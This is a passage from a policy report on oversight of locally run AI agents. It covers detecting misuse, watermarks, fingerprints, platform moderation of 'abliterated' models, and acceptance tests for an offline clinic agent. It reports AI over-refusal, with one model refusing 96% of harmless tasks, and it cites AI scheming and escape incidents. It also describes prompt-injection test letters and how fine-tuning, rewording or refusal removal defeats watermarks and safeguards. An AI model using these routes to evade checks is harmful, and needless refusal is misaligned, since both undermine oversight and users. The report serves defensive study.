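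A requirement for all personal computers would be much harder to defend. A hostile owner could use an older computer, hide a second one or run an unlocked model, so the rule would mostly bind people who never meant to evade it. Somebody would also have to decide which software to approve, and would probably leave out a student's home-made harness or a researcher's modified model. The reports could also reveal what people run on their own machines, an objection also raised against compulsory scanning of personal devices.

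Even an imperfect rule might stop careless and unskilled misusers, but many of them would never alter the default software anyway. Individual services could provide the same protection against the rest, with less burden on users, by requiring attestation themselves. For example, a bank could accept automated payments only from an attested agent, and customers who didn't want their computers checked could still approve each payment themselves.

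## Detecting misuse from outside the machine

An owner who intends harm can refuse attestation, delete the logs and run a model that has no lock. But to hurt anyone else, the agent has to act on a system the owner doesn't control, and the owner has to get the model from somewhere. Outsiders can therefore look for the agent's effects on its targets and track the models and tools that are shared publicly.

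### Twelve traces and what is left of them

In their study for the research group Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues listed 12 traces of AI systems that outsiders can find in public sources. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity operations and non-proliferation intelligence. They also compared four ways to deploy an agent: in a cloud environment that the organisation manages, inside a vendor's product, in a hybrid set-up, and fully locally.

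The interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the companies that run the most capable models. One said such a model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors. Few companies can host one, and an agent that relies on it has to contact one of them at every step. The same interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", but a fully local agent sends no such traffic.

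The study covers AI systems that get out of human control, either by escaping and gathering resources or by going beyond their task inside an institution. In many such cases, someone near the agent would want to report it, but a hostile owner would rather hide it, which removes several more traces. The last column of the table applies the list to agents with hostile owners.

| Trace | Feasibility / value, as the study rates them | Fully local agent, hostile owner |
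|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of misbehaviour that users publish | High / high | Lost, since the owner won't publish them |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than its goal warrants | High / high | Remains if a victim sees the work |
| Traffic to companies that run models | Medium / high | Missing |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium / high | Lost, since only the owner sees them |
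| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low / high | Remains on other people's machines |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings | High / medium | Mostly missing for a private person |
| Activity in public code repositories, leaked keys | High / medium | Remains if the agent contributes code |
| Reports in incident databases | High / medium | Remains if a victim reports the harm |
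| A vendor's security record | Medium / medium | Missing, since there is no vendor |
| Habits, such as favourite domain names | Medium / medium | Remains on servers the agent sets up |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium / medium | Mostly lost without the owner's logs |
| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium / low | Remains, but is easy to disguise |

Six traces remain at least in part, and all six require the agent to interact with something outside the owner's machine. Bollinger and colleagues' shorter summary for fully local agents lists only data that leaks through unapproved AI tools and flaws that agents introduce into public code. They warn that even this list overstates what outsiders can see.

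Published transcripts reveal only the incidents that users choose to share. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched more than 183,000 conversations that people had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as an AI system deceiving its users or getting round a safeguard. Many of those users presumably shared the conversation because the behaviour surprised or annoyed them. A fraudster whose agent follows instructions has no such reason to share a transcript.

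Victims have a reason to report misuse, but they first have to notice the harm, suspect that an agent caused it, and know where to send the report. Bollinger and colleagues found no arrangement that commits a government or the industry to investigate such reports.

### What a website, network or code repository can recognise

A website can look for visitors who type too fast, stay active around the clock or lack the features of an ordinary browser. Interviewees suggested similar signs, including posts that appear within a single millisecond. Simple bots often fail checks that require the browser to run a small script, but an agent that operates a real browser passes them. It can also wait between clicks if its owner is in no hurry.

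People have long tried to flag unusual network behaviour automatically, but a security engineer with experience of this work told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written lists of known attack patterns worked better. They can catch an agent that reuses a known attack, just as they would catch a person.

Code repositories keep a public history of every accepted change, so anyone can look for accounts that submit work continuously for days. This method may become less useful. The same engineer said that people increasingly don't send AI-modified code back to public projects, because they don't trust it enough to put their names on it.

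Another interviewee proposed looking for habits that agents may have, such as favouring particular domain names or cloud companies, or leaving misplaced emojis in the health checks they write for a server. These habits might even be a clue to which model acted. But a software engineer thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, since both use the same devices and websites.

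Nobody had confirmed a real loss of control, so Bollinger and colleagues couldn't test these signs on one, and the error rates are unknown. Because harmful visits are rare, false alarms would have to be very rare too for most alarms to be correct. Suppose an online shop gets a million visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents testing stolen card numbers. If a detector catches 90% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of other visits, about eleven out of twelve alarms will be false.

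Even if the shop could detect automation perfectly, it wouldn't know why an agent was visiting. The agent might be comparing prices for a customer or filling in forms for someone who can't use a mouse. The shop couldn't identify the model from the clicks either, because its website receives only what the harness sends, and one harness can work with many models.

The shop can avoid both problems by judging the action instead of the visitor. It can limit the number of card attempts per account and ask the cardholder's bank to confirm each payment, which hinders fraudsters whether or not they use an agent. The engineer who dismissed technical differences likewise recommended using the same defences against agents as against human attackers.

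### Finding model servers left open to the internet

Some local agents are visible because their owners made a mistake. A local model server such as Ollama normally accepts requests only from the same computer. An owner who wants to reach it from a phone may change that setting and accidentally open the server to the whole internet without a password. Researchers can find such servers in three steps:

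1. Send a connection request to the server program's usual port, a numbered entry point, on every public address. The older and still common address system has about 3.7 billion public addresses, so at a million requests a second this takes about an hour.
2. If a server answers, ask it which models are installed.
3. Record the model names and repeat the scan on other days.

Decoy servers run by security researchers inflate a raw count of addresses, and one home computer may appear under several addresses in a month. The scan usually misses computers behind an ordinary home router and servers that use a different port. It will also miss a hostile owner who takes a little care.

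Scans mostly find servers left open by careless owners, who still benefit from a warning. An attacker can use an open server as a free host, and investigators who trace the activity will reach the owner's machine instead of the attacker's. A server's list of installed models doesn't show who used them or for what.

### Training a watermark into the weights

If an agent writes a fraudulent email, the wording may contain evidence of the model behind it. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's output that the publisher can test for. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding token mark part of the vocabulary as "green", and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the detector counts the green tokens, g, in a text of n tokens and calculates:

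z = (g − n/4) ÷ √(n × 1/4 × 3/4)

An ordinary 200-token text has about 50 green tokens. If a text has 80, z is 30 ÷ 6.1 = 4.9, and a score that high would happen by chance in about one text in two million.

A hosting company can add this preference each time the model chooses a token. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls that step and can leave it out, so the publisher has to build the pattern into the weights. One method is *distillation*:

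1. Take the original model and add the preference for green tokens. This is the teacher.
2. Train a copy, the student, to reproduce the teacher's altered probabilities, so that it favours green tokens even when nobody adds the preference.
3. Publish the student, and keep the key and the original model private.

A method called GaussMark needs no training. The publisher adds small random numbers to some of the weights and keeps the list of those numbers, k, as the key. To test a text, the publisher works out in which direction, d, the same weights in the original model would have to move to make the text more likely. The score measures how well this direction matches the key:

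score = (k · d) ÷ (σ × ‖d‖)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers and ‖d‖ is the length of d. For text unrelated to the key, the scores follow a standard bell curve, so only 1% exceed 2.33. Text from the marked model tends to score higher. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) added a round of training that rewards the model for high-scoring text while keeping the writing good.

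With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary texts, Zhao and colleagues detected 96.4% of 200-token news passages from a Qwen model and 98.2% from a Llama model. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the student and the detector's pattern together. Their detector detected 92% and wrongly flagged 1.06% of human texts. They also put different watermarks in three models. Each detector recognised 91 to 92% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the others', so a watermark can show which publisher's model wrote a text.

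### How long a watermark lasts

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that ordinary further training removed an early watermark of this kind. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) then tested several methods against common changes to open-weight models. The table shows its results for distillation next to those of Xue and colleagues. The models and false-alarm rates differ, so the figures can be compared within a column but not between columns.

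| Change to the model | Distillation, Llama 2 7B (5% false alarms) | Xue and colleagues' method, Llama 3 8B (1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 79–91% |
| Equal blend with the unmarked original | 50% | 28% |
| 500 steps of full training on general web text | 35% | – |
| 300 steps of training on maths | – | 43% |
| 500 steps of full training on maths | 75% | – |
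| 1,500 steps of training on maths | – | 17% |

Most home users only quantize a model, which does little damage to the watermark. Blending is less of a threat than the table suggests, because a publisher can keep the unmarked original private. Further training is the serious problem, since people often fine-tune open-weight models and may erase the watermark without knowing it was there.

Newer watermarks survive further training better. Zhao and colleagues' watermark remained fairly detectable after 1,500 steps of lighter training that adds an adapter. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds its watermark into the layer that turns the model's internal numbers into word probabilities, and reports better resistance to further training than earlier methods, but its detector doesn't yet have a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Training on more marked text also helps. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained the small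 GPT-2 model on 9 billion marked tokens instead of 40 million, detection after 2,500 steps of training on web text rose from 47% to 63%. They note that this would be expensive for larger models.

Someone can often remove the mark from a model's text by rewording it, without retraining the model. When Xue and colleagues had another model reword the marked texts, detection fell to 32% after one round and 17% after three. Zhao and colleagues' watermark survived mild rewording in about 84% of texts and stronger rewording in about a quarter.

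A weak watermark can still help identify a large campaign. Suppose a fraud ring sends 2,000 different emails of about 200 tokens each, written by a model whose watermark detection rate has fallen to 17%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 340 of the emails would test positive, compared with about 20 if the model had no watermark. This assumes the emails are independent, so 2,000 copies of one template would count as a single text.

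Watermarks are much less suited to an agent's actions than to its text. Xue and colleagues recognised 82% of the final answers from a watermarked Llama agent, but they didn't test its intermediate actions. The agent's accuracy on its tasks fell by 8.4%. A tool call that copies a file leaves the model little choice of words, and a website receives only clicks. A watermark may therefore help to trace a scam email, but it is unlikely to help with a break-in.

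Criminals can also use a model that never had a watermark, including any already in circulation. Tse and colleagues therefore list the lack of enforceable labels on AI-generated content among the risks of releasing weights.

### Tracing a modified model to its source

A *fingerprint* identifies the release a modified model came from, whereas a watermark links a text to a model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes how a publisher can plant a fingerprint by training the model on secret pairs of triggers and responses. For example, the model might learn to answer "violet anvil 40" with "harbour", which an unrelated model would almost never do. To check a suspect model, the publisher enters the trigger and looks for the paired response.

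In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted fingerprints survived quantization, and most survived further training on two public datasets. Blending two models can damage fingerprints more. One method tested in *CTCC* (2025) failed even when the fingerprinted model made up 80% of the blend. An owner who suspects a fingerprint can also search for the trigger and train the response away.

Other methods don't plant anything, so they also work on models that are already public. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1,000 unfinished sentences, such as "The bright star known as Antares was visible even from", and compares how two models continue them. If the two models agree much more often than unrelated models do, one probably derives from the other. On one set of models, at least 98% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 83 to 86% of all the real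 ones. On another set, it found only about two thirds.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts designed to reveal which token in a pair a model prefers. Using only the models' answers, it recognised 94% of the further-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and 88% of those of Mistral 7B, with very few false matches.

Investigators who have the weights can compare the models' internal computations. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one such method gave similarity scores close to 1 for every pair of a fine-tuned model and its source, while scores based on the weights dropped for some of these pairs. The method's scores are useful only if unrelated models score much lower, since a method that gave any two models a score near 1 would do equally well on that test.

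All these tests need access to the suspect model, and only the fraudster can query a model on their own computer. The police can test it after they seize the computer, but the result identifies only the release. A match with GLM-5.3 doesn't narrow the suspects beyond everyone who ever downloaded GLM-5.3 or a copy of it.

### Hosting platforms as a control point

A hosting platform has access to the model before the fraudster does. Hugging Face, for example, can refuse or remove a file. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer.

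Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these. In early October the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November it still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, available to users who accept certain conditions. It also hosted a different uploader's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators say they tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others, and it is hard to work out a rule from these cases.

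Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, says the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". A security tester may have good reason to want such a model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from distributing models without them to everyone. The difference is greatest for unskilled misusers, who may not be able to alter a model but can easily download an altered copy.

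A platform can't rely on tags to find uncensored models, because uploaders could leave out the tags to avoid a ban. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models as uncensored, and all 84 in a random sample were confirmed to be so. One of the 11,598, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads and is an original release, so a ban on altered models wouldn't cover it.

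### Use restrictions that disappear along the way

Some publishers forbid harmful uses in a model's licence, which can give a platform grounds to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face staff took down a model of Xi Jinping singing because it broke the licence of a project it was built on. Platforms can enforce such restrictions more easily if they stay attached when people modify and republish the model.

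Models built on other models often don't carry the original licence terms. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models with a recorded parent or descendant and found a licence risk or conflict in 55.46% of them. Most of these were missing or faulty labels, so this doesn't mean that half the uploaders broke a licence. But some models built on Llama 3 had lost its restrictions and carried the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In the Gemma family, half of the direct descendants had no licence information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when the Gemma licence changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's list of forbidden uses.

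More restrictions disappear when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms. A hostile owner will ignore any licence, so the loss matters mostly to honest firms and to platforms that need a reason to remove something. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders who need compliance to add a contract or gated access, where users must meet conditions before they can download the files.

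Fingerprints could let a platform check uploads without trusting their labels. The platform would first test whether a new upload derives from a model of concern, then whether it still refuses harmful requests. Hugging Face has 3.27 million public repositories, so a false-match rate of 0.6% would produce almost 20,000 false matches, though the refusal test would clear many of them. The platform would also have to run every suspect model, which requires data-centre hardware for models the size of GLM-5.3.

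Beyond what the law requires, each platform decides what to remove, and other platforms don't have to follow. One of the infected files that Hugging Face disabled in November was still available from Ollama. Heretic is on GitHub, so people can also recreate a removed model from the original weights. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries. Removal therefore delays a determined misuser only briefly, and helps most against people who would take whatever the main site offers.

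### Working back from a fraud

Suppose several firms receive convincing payment reminders that list a stranger's bank details. Their reports are the first useful evidence, because they let the bank freeze the account and the email company suspend the mailbox while other firms are still deciding whether to pay. Both companies can act without knowing whether an agent wrote the messages.

If the investigators collect enough emails, they can ask model publishers to test them for watermarks. A match would suggest which model the fraudster used, and the publisher could warn other firms about the style of attack. The match wouldn't identify the fraudster, but the bank account might, if the fraudster opened it or withdrew the money in person.

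Once the police have the computer, a fingerprint can show which release its model came from, and a matching hash can show that the file is an exact copy of a published one. If access to that file was restricted, the platform may be able to identify the accounts that had it. This helps prove the case and perhaps find other users of the same model, but by then some of the firms have already paid.

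## Testing the set-up and setting duties for organisations that deploy offline agents

An organisation with an offline agent gets very little evidence of failures from outside, because the agent visits no websites and sends no emails. What evidence it does get usually comes after the harm. The organisation therefore has to find most failures itself, preferably before the agent starts work.

At a small clinic that gets about 60 letters a day from hospitals and laboratories, a receptionist might scan them on a workstation with no internet connection, where an agent runs on a quantized open-weight model. The agent reads each letter and copies it into the patient's folder. If the letter asks for something, such as a blood test, the agent adds an entry to the doctor's task list. Patients' details stay in the building, but the agent can still file a letter under the wrong patient, and a letter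 can contain a planted instruction.

### Who is responsible for what

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems that are already in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combined comments from more than 250 participants with a review of 87 papers. NIST published the result in March 2026 as AI 800-4. Participants asked who should do the monitoring, who should fix the problems and, if a monitor finds something, "who can act on it". The document collects such questions and doesn't try to settle them, so each organisation needs its own answers. The clinic's might be:

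| Part | Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | IT contractor | Records the file's source and hash, and tests each new version |
| Harness, guard and permissions | IT contractor | Sets the agent's limits and installs updates |
| Logs | Practice manager | Checks a sample every month and decides who may read them |
| Alarms | Receptionist, then duty doctor | The receptionist stops the agent, and the doctor decides whether to contact a patient |

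The manager checks the logs so that the contractor doesn't review their own work. Each person also needs a deputy in case an alarm comes on their day off.

The table leaves out the model's publisher because the publisher doesn't know the clinic exists. The contractor has to choose among overlapping safety tools that often don't work together, a problem that *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes for developers who use open models.

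The clinic also has to know which models it has. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the security company Wiz found that 63% of the organisations it examined ran AI models themselves. Of those, 68% had at least some models that came inside other companies' software, and for 18% all of them did. Wiz looked at cloud systems, but a clinic's scanning or records software could also contain a model, so the manager should ask the suppliers whether it does.

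### The acceptance test

The clinic can test the whole set-up in six steps before the agent handles real letters:

1. List the outcomes the clinic can't accept.
2. Write tasks that could lead to each outcome, and a harmless task to match each one.
3. Run them all on the actual workstation, with the same model file, guard, permissions and standing instructions that the clinic will use. Replace the patient records with a copy full of invented patients.
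4. Count the misses (a forbidden outcome happens), the false alarms (the set-up blocks or questions a harmless task) and the delay per letter.
5. Compare the folders before and after the test. Every new, changed or missing file should have an entry in the log, which the clinic should protect against later changes.
6. Stop the agent halfway through a batch, find the half-finished letters and restore the records from a backup. The receptionist should do this without the contractor's help, and somebody should time it.

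The first two steps might produce a list like this:

| Forbidden outcome | Harmful task | Matched harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| A letter in the wrong record | A letter whose small print tells the agent to file it under another patient | The same letter with visiting hours in the small print |
| An urgent request missing from the task list | A request for an urgent scan, with a planted line saying that no task is needed | A letter reporting a normal scan that needs no follow-up |
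| A deleted letter | A request to delete a patient's complaint before an inspection | A request to copy the complaint into the inspection folder |
| Invented content in a record | A barely legible letter that the agent has to summarise | A clear letter that the agent has to summarise |

Invented content is on the list because medical software has already produced it. François and colleagues cite research in which speech-to-text tools added violent language and imaginary treatments to patients' records. The clinic can avoid most of this risk by having the agent file the scanned letter without summarising it.

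The matching tasks follow Nakao and Takemoto's method in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). They wrote 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as one to show a patient's records on the room's television, and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless instruction of similar length and structure. The model could not simply add "do not", because the harmless version had to give the robot something useful to do.

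Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models, which on average broke medical ethics rules on 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. Many of the models were old, and another language model judged the results, so these averages are a poor guide to how a current model will file letters. Pairing harmful instructions with harmless ones was still useful. When they added a reminder to behave responsibly, one small medical model went from refusing 7% of the harmless instructions to refusing 96%, but it still broke the rules on more than 70% of the harmful ones. A tester who ran only the harmful instructions would have seen a slight improvement and missed that the model had become useless.

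Most models were worse at refusing plausible instructions, such as changing the settings on a medical device, than openly destructive ones. The clinic's list should therefore include many routine requests that a receptionist might make.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the set-up misses a share *p* of harmful tasks. The chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

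(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the clinic runs 60 harmful tasks without a miss, it can claim only that the miss rate is below 5%. It needs 300 tasks without a miss to claim a rate below 1%. A single miss in *n* tasks raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 tasks.

A safety check can look much more reliable in a small test than it is. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) introduces a quick check that flagged all ten of the risky model versions in the study. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for the share of risky versions it catches extends down to 72%.

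The same rule applies to ordinary mistakes. If the agent files 300 test letters without an error, its error rate is probably below 1%, but a clinic that files 60 letters a day, five days a week, could still have three misfiled letters a week. To show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 test letters with no errors. Rao and colleagues describe a lack of examples with known correct answers as a common obstacle to monitoring, but a clinic has an archive of letters that staff have already filed. At 20 seconds a letter, the agent could file 3,000 of them in a copy of the records in about 17 hours. Staff make filing errors too, so someone has to check by hand each letter that the agent and staff filed differently.

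Trials count as independent only if they differ in more than minor details. If the contractor writes ten letters and changes the patient's name 30 times in each, that is closer to ten trials than to 300. Running the same letter again may add nothing. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) generated 100 replies twice on the same machine, always taking the most probable next token, and every reply in the second run matched the first. At settings that allow random variation, repeats show how often a given letter causes trouble, but they don't replace new letters.

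After a miss, the contractor will change the set-up and test again. The second test needs new tasks, because the set-up now has a fix for the old ones.

### Why planned tests understate new attacks

The 3/*n* rule covers only tasks like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for a different kind. In CAISI's hijacking test of GLM-5.2, for example, only attacks that adapted to the model succeeded.

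*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models and guards on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and found that the guards often failed when the request was indirect and clinically plausible. An instruction planted in a hospital letter would probably have both qualities, so guards might miss it too.

Results from one kind of attack also poorly predict results from another, so a tester who uses only one can miss a change in the model's behaviour. Kaya tested small models with ordinary jailbreak prompts and, separately, by forcing them to begin with the opening words of a compliant reply. Compression to 4 bits made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply in the forced test but had no clear effect in the jailbreak test. Llama-3.2-3B changed only in the jailbreak test, where it complied less often.

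Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, as Rao and colleagues note, so the clinic should use realistic names and letterheads instead of "Test Patient 1". It should also put some of the planted instructions late in a long batch. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in three-turn conversations, and several medical models had low safety scores by the third turn.

The clinic can narrow the gap by asking someone who didn't build the set-up to write some of the harmful tasks and keep them secret from the contractor. It can't close the gap, so it should set the agent's permissions so that an unforeseen attack can do only damage the clinic can repair. For example, it could let the agent copy letters but not delete them.

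### When to test again

The NIST document leaves open how often to test again and what should trigger it. For the clinic, any change to what the agent is or can do is a sensible trigger:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Anything | The whole test |
| Fine-tuning | Weaker refusals | The whole test |
| Different quantization | More or fewer refusals | All harmful and harmless tasks |
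| New tool | Outcomes that weren't possible before | The whole test, with a longer list of forbidden outcomes |
| Harness update | Looser permissions, gaps in the log | Permission, log, stopping and restoring checks, plus a sample of tasks |
| New standing instructions | Needless refusals | All harmful and harmless tasks |

The letters can change as well. A hospital may redesign its forms, so that the patient's name appears where the doctor's name used to be. A yearly test with recent letters would catch this even if nothing on the workstation has changed.

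Quantization belongs on the list because a compressed model can keep its quality but refuse fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar compared 51 versions of six models. In nine versions, a standard measure of quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular compression methods. The six versions in Q4_K_M, a common format for local models, changed by less than three points, though Kadadekar still rejected one of them after further checks. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 4-bit model, which still followed instructions well but was more deceptive and complied with harmful requests more often.

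Compression can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya found that 4-bit compression cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts from 45% to 34.8%, but the model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The Q4_K_M format had no clear effect on that model or on Qwen2.5-3B, while another format with the same number of bits per weight did affect Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M therefore looks like a reasonable first choice, but the clinic still has to test the file it will use. The models tested all had at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be affected less.

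The clinic should run the same tasks on the old and new versions and count the tasks that only one version fails. Some results will differ by chance. Even 8-bit compression, which barely changed the overall rate of harmful replies, changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of Kaya's prompts in the forced test. If only the old version fails five tasks and only the new one fails six, there is little evidence of a real change. Llama-3.2-3B's results split 54 to 13, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The clinic should still investigate every new miss that involves a forbidden outcome.

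### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

The clinic may want to fine-tune the model on its old letters so that the agent learns how staff file them. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data are harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces this finding to Qi and colleagues in 2023, and to He and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that harmless examples are especially damaging when they resemble harmful ones.

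Newer experiments show that fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even training on the examples least likely to conflict with the safety training raised Llama's rate above 50%.

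Those figures come from training all the weights on a data-centre processor. A clinic with one graphics card would more likely train an adapter, which did much less harm. After 100 examples, the rates were 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, slightly lower than before the training. After 5,000 examples, they reached 44.8% and 9.1%. A clinic that receives 60 letters a day would have 5,000 to train on in about four months.

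Harmless fine-tuning can make larger models more harmful too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found this effect in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training an adapter on school maths problems weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found the same problem in agents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless web tasks, and its success rate on such tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. The share of harmful web tasks it completed also rose, from 23.8% to 61.9%, and its refusals fell from 31.8% to 7.9%. Some of the extra harm reflects greater skill. Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful web tasks after training (12.7%, up from 3.2%) but also completed four times as many. In the coding tests, all three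 open models refused less after training.

A model someone else has trained for medical work needs the same scrutiny. In *JMedEthicBench*, two medical models scored lower on safety than the general models they came from, 4.50 against 5.60 for the smaller and 4.85 against 6.40 for the larger. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 such pairs and found the medical version safer in seven, so the clinic can't assume that a medical model is either safer or less safe.

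The damage seems fairly easy to repair. Guo and colleagues found that the model still detected harmful requests internally, but its last layers no longer turned this into a refusal. After the 100-example training, further training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero, and after the 5,000-example training, 50 were enough. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The clinic could add such examples to its own training, then use the harmless tasks to check that the model hasn't started refusing ordinary letters.

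All these studies measured how models respond to harmful requests from a user, and none measured whether fine-tuning makes an agent more likely to obey an instruction hidden in a letter. Their results are a good reason to repeat the test after fine-tuning, but they can't replace it.

### What organisations running open models do

In a survey for McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, 63% of respondents said their organisation used an open model. There is much less evidence on how carefully organisations look after these models, and that evidence isn't encouraging.

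For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year and found open Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses. They tracked five known security flaws and found that owners installed a fixed version at only 0.43 to 2.90% of the vulnerable addresses, depending on the flaw. The true share of owners who updated is probably higher, because about a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day and some owners will have moved to a new address with newer software. Such scans also mostly find careless owners.

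Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) covers more than 1,200 organisations. It found that over half of those building with AI had given agent software access to their cloud systems without guardrails. Orca sells cloud security, so it has a reason to stress such gaps.

Both studies mostly cover machines in the cloud, and researchers can't scan an offline workstation. Operators of offline sites may be more careful, since someone chose to disconnect the site. But they also get fewer reminders to update, and nobody outside would notice if they failed to update.

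### Replacing what an offline site lacks

One workshop participant asked NIST how to monitor a system in an "air-gapped" environment (one disconnected from outside networks), but the document offers no method. An offline site can partly replace each of the things it lacks, which are automatic updates, current reports of attacks and regular outside review.

Updates still matter offline because a malicious PDF can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. The clinic could install them on a fixed day each month:

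1. The contractor downloads the updates on another computer and checks each publisher's digital signature, which shows that the file came from the holder of the publisher's key and that nobody has changed it since.
2. The contractor tests the updates on a spare machine with the same settings, then signs the whole package.
3. Someone carries the package to the clinic on a disc. The workstation accepts only packages with the contractor's signature.
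4. The contractor repeats the parts of the acceptance test that the change calls for.
5. The clinic keeps the previous version for a month in case it has to go back.

A signature doesn't show that a file is safe. Whoever uploaded the infected GGUF files to Hugging Face could have signed them too, so the clinic should still check where a file came from and test it. If an attacker could exploit a serious flaw through a letter, the clinic should stop the agent rather than wait for the next scheduled update.

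The contractor can also read security reports on an ordinary computer and bring the relevant ones along with the updates. If a report describes a new way to hide instructions in a scanned page, the contractor can turn it into a test letter and add it to the acceptance test.

For the monthly log review, the manager could pick 60 letters at random and check where each one went. If the check finds no errors, it supports an error rate below 5% for that month. Five months without errors, or 300 letters, support a rate below 1%, but only if the set-up hasn't changed. After a change, the count starts again. The sample has to be random because checking only the letters that raised alarms would miss any errors that didn't raise one.

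Participants told NIST that outside evaluations are often one-off. The clinic could sign a contract for a yearly evaluation, or agree with another clinic to test each other's agents. The outside tester would bring unseen test letters, work on the premises and take away only the numbers of misses and false alarms, so no patient's letter leaves the building. If two clinics tested each other's agents, each would also learn about the other's failures.

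### Duties that grow with the agent's reach

Cost and a shortage of trained staff are among the main barriers to monitoring in the NIST document, and a clinic can't do everything a hospital can. It can reduce the work by giving the agent less to do. If the receptionist reads every letter for urgent requests and the agent only files, an error is less likely to delay someone's treatment. Apart from anything the law requires, reasonable duties would be:

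- **For any agent:** keep a record of the model's source and hash, name a responsible person and a deputy, limit the agent's permissions, log its actions and make sure staff can stop it.
- **If it can change records that people rely on:** run at least 300 harmful tasks with matching harmless ones, rehearse restoring the data, check a random sample every month and test again after each change.
- **If it can also send messages, spend money or use the internet:** have a person approve payments and messages to new recipients, install security fixes within days and give outsiders a way to report harm.
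- **If it can affect medical treatment or control equipment:** have a qualified person confirm each such action, bring in an outside tester before first use and every year, and make sure the agent stops if its monitor does.

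## What the law can reasonably require

The duties suggested for the clinic are good practice, and a clinic that ignores them may never be challenged. A lawmaker could make them compulsory, and could also put duties on the model's publisher, the website that distributes the model, the company that makes the harness, or a person who runs an agent at home. These parties differ greatly in what they can do about an agent and in whether anyone would notice if they did nothing.

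### Four tests

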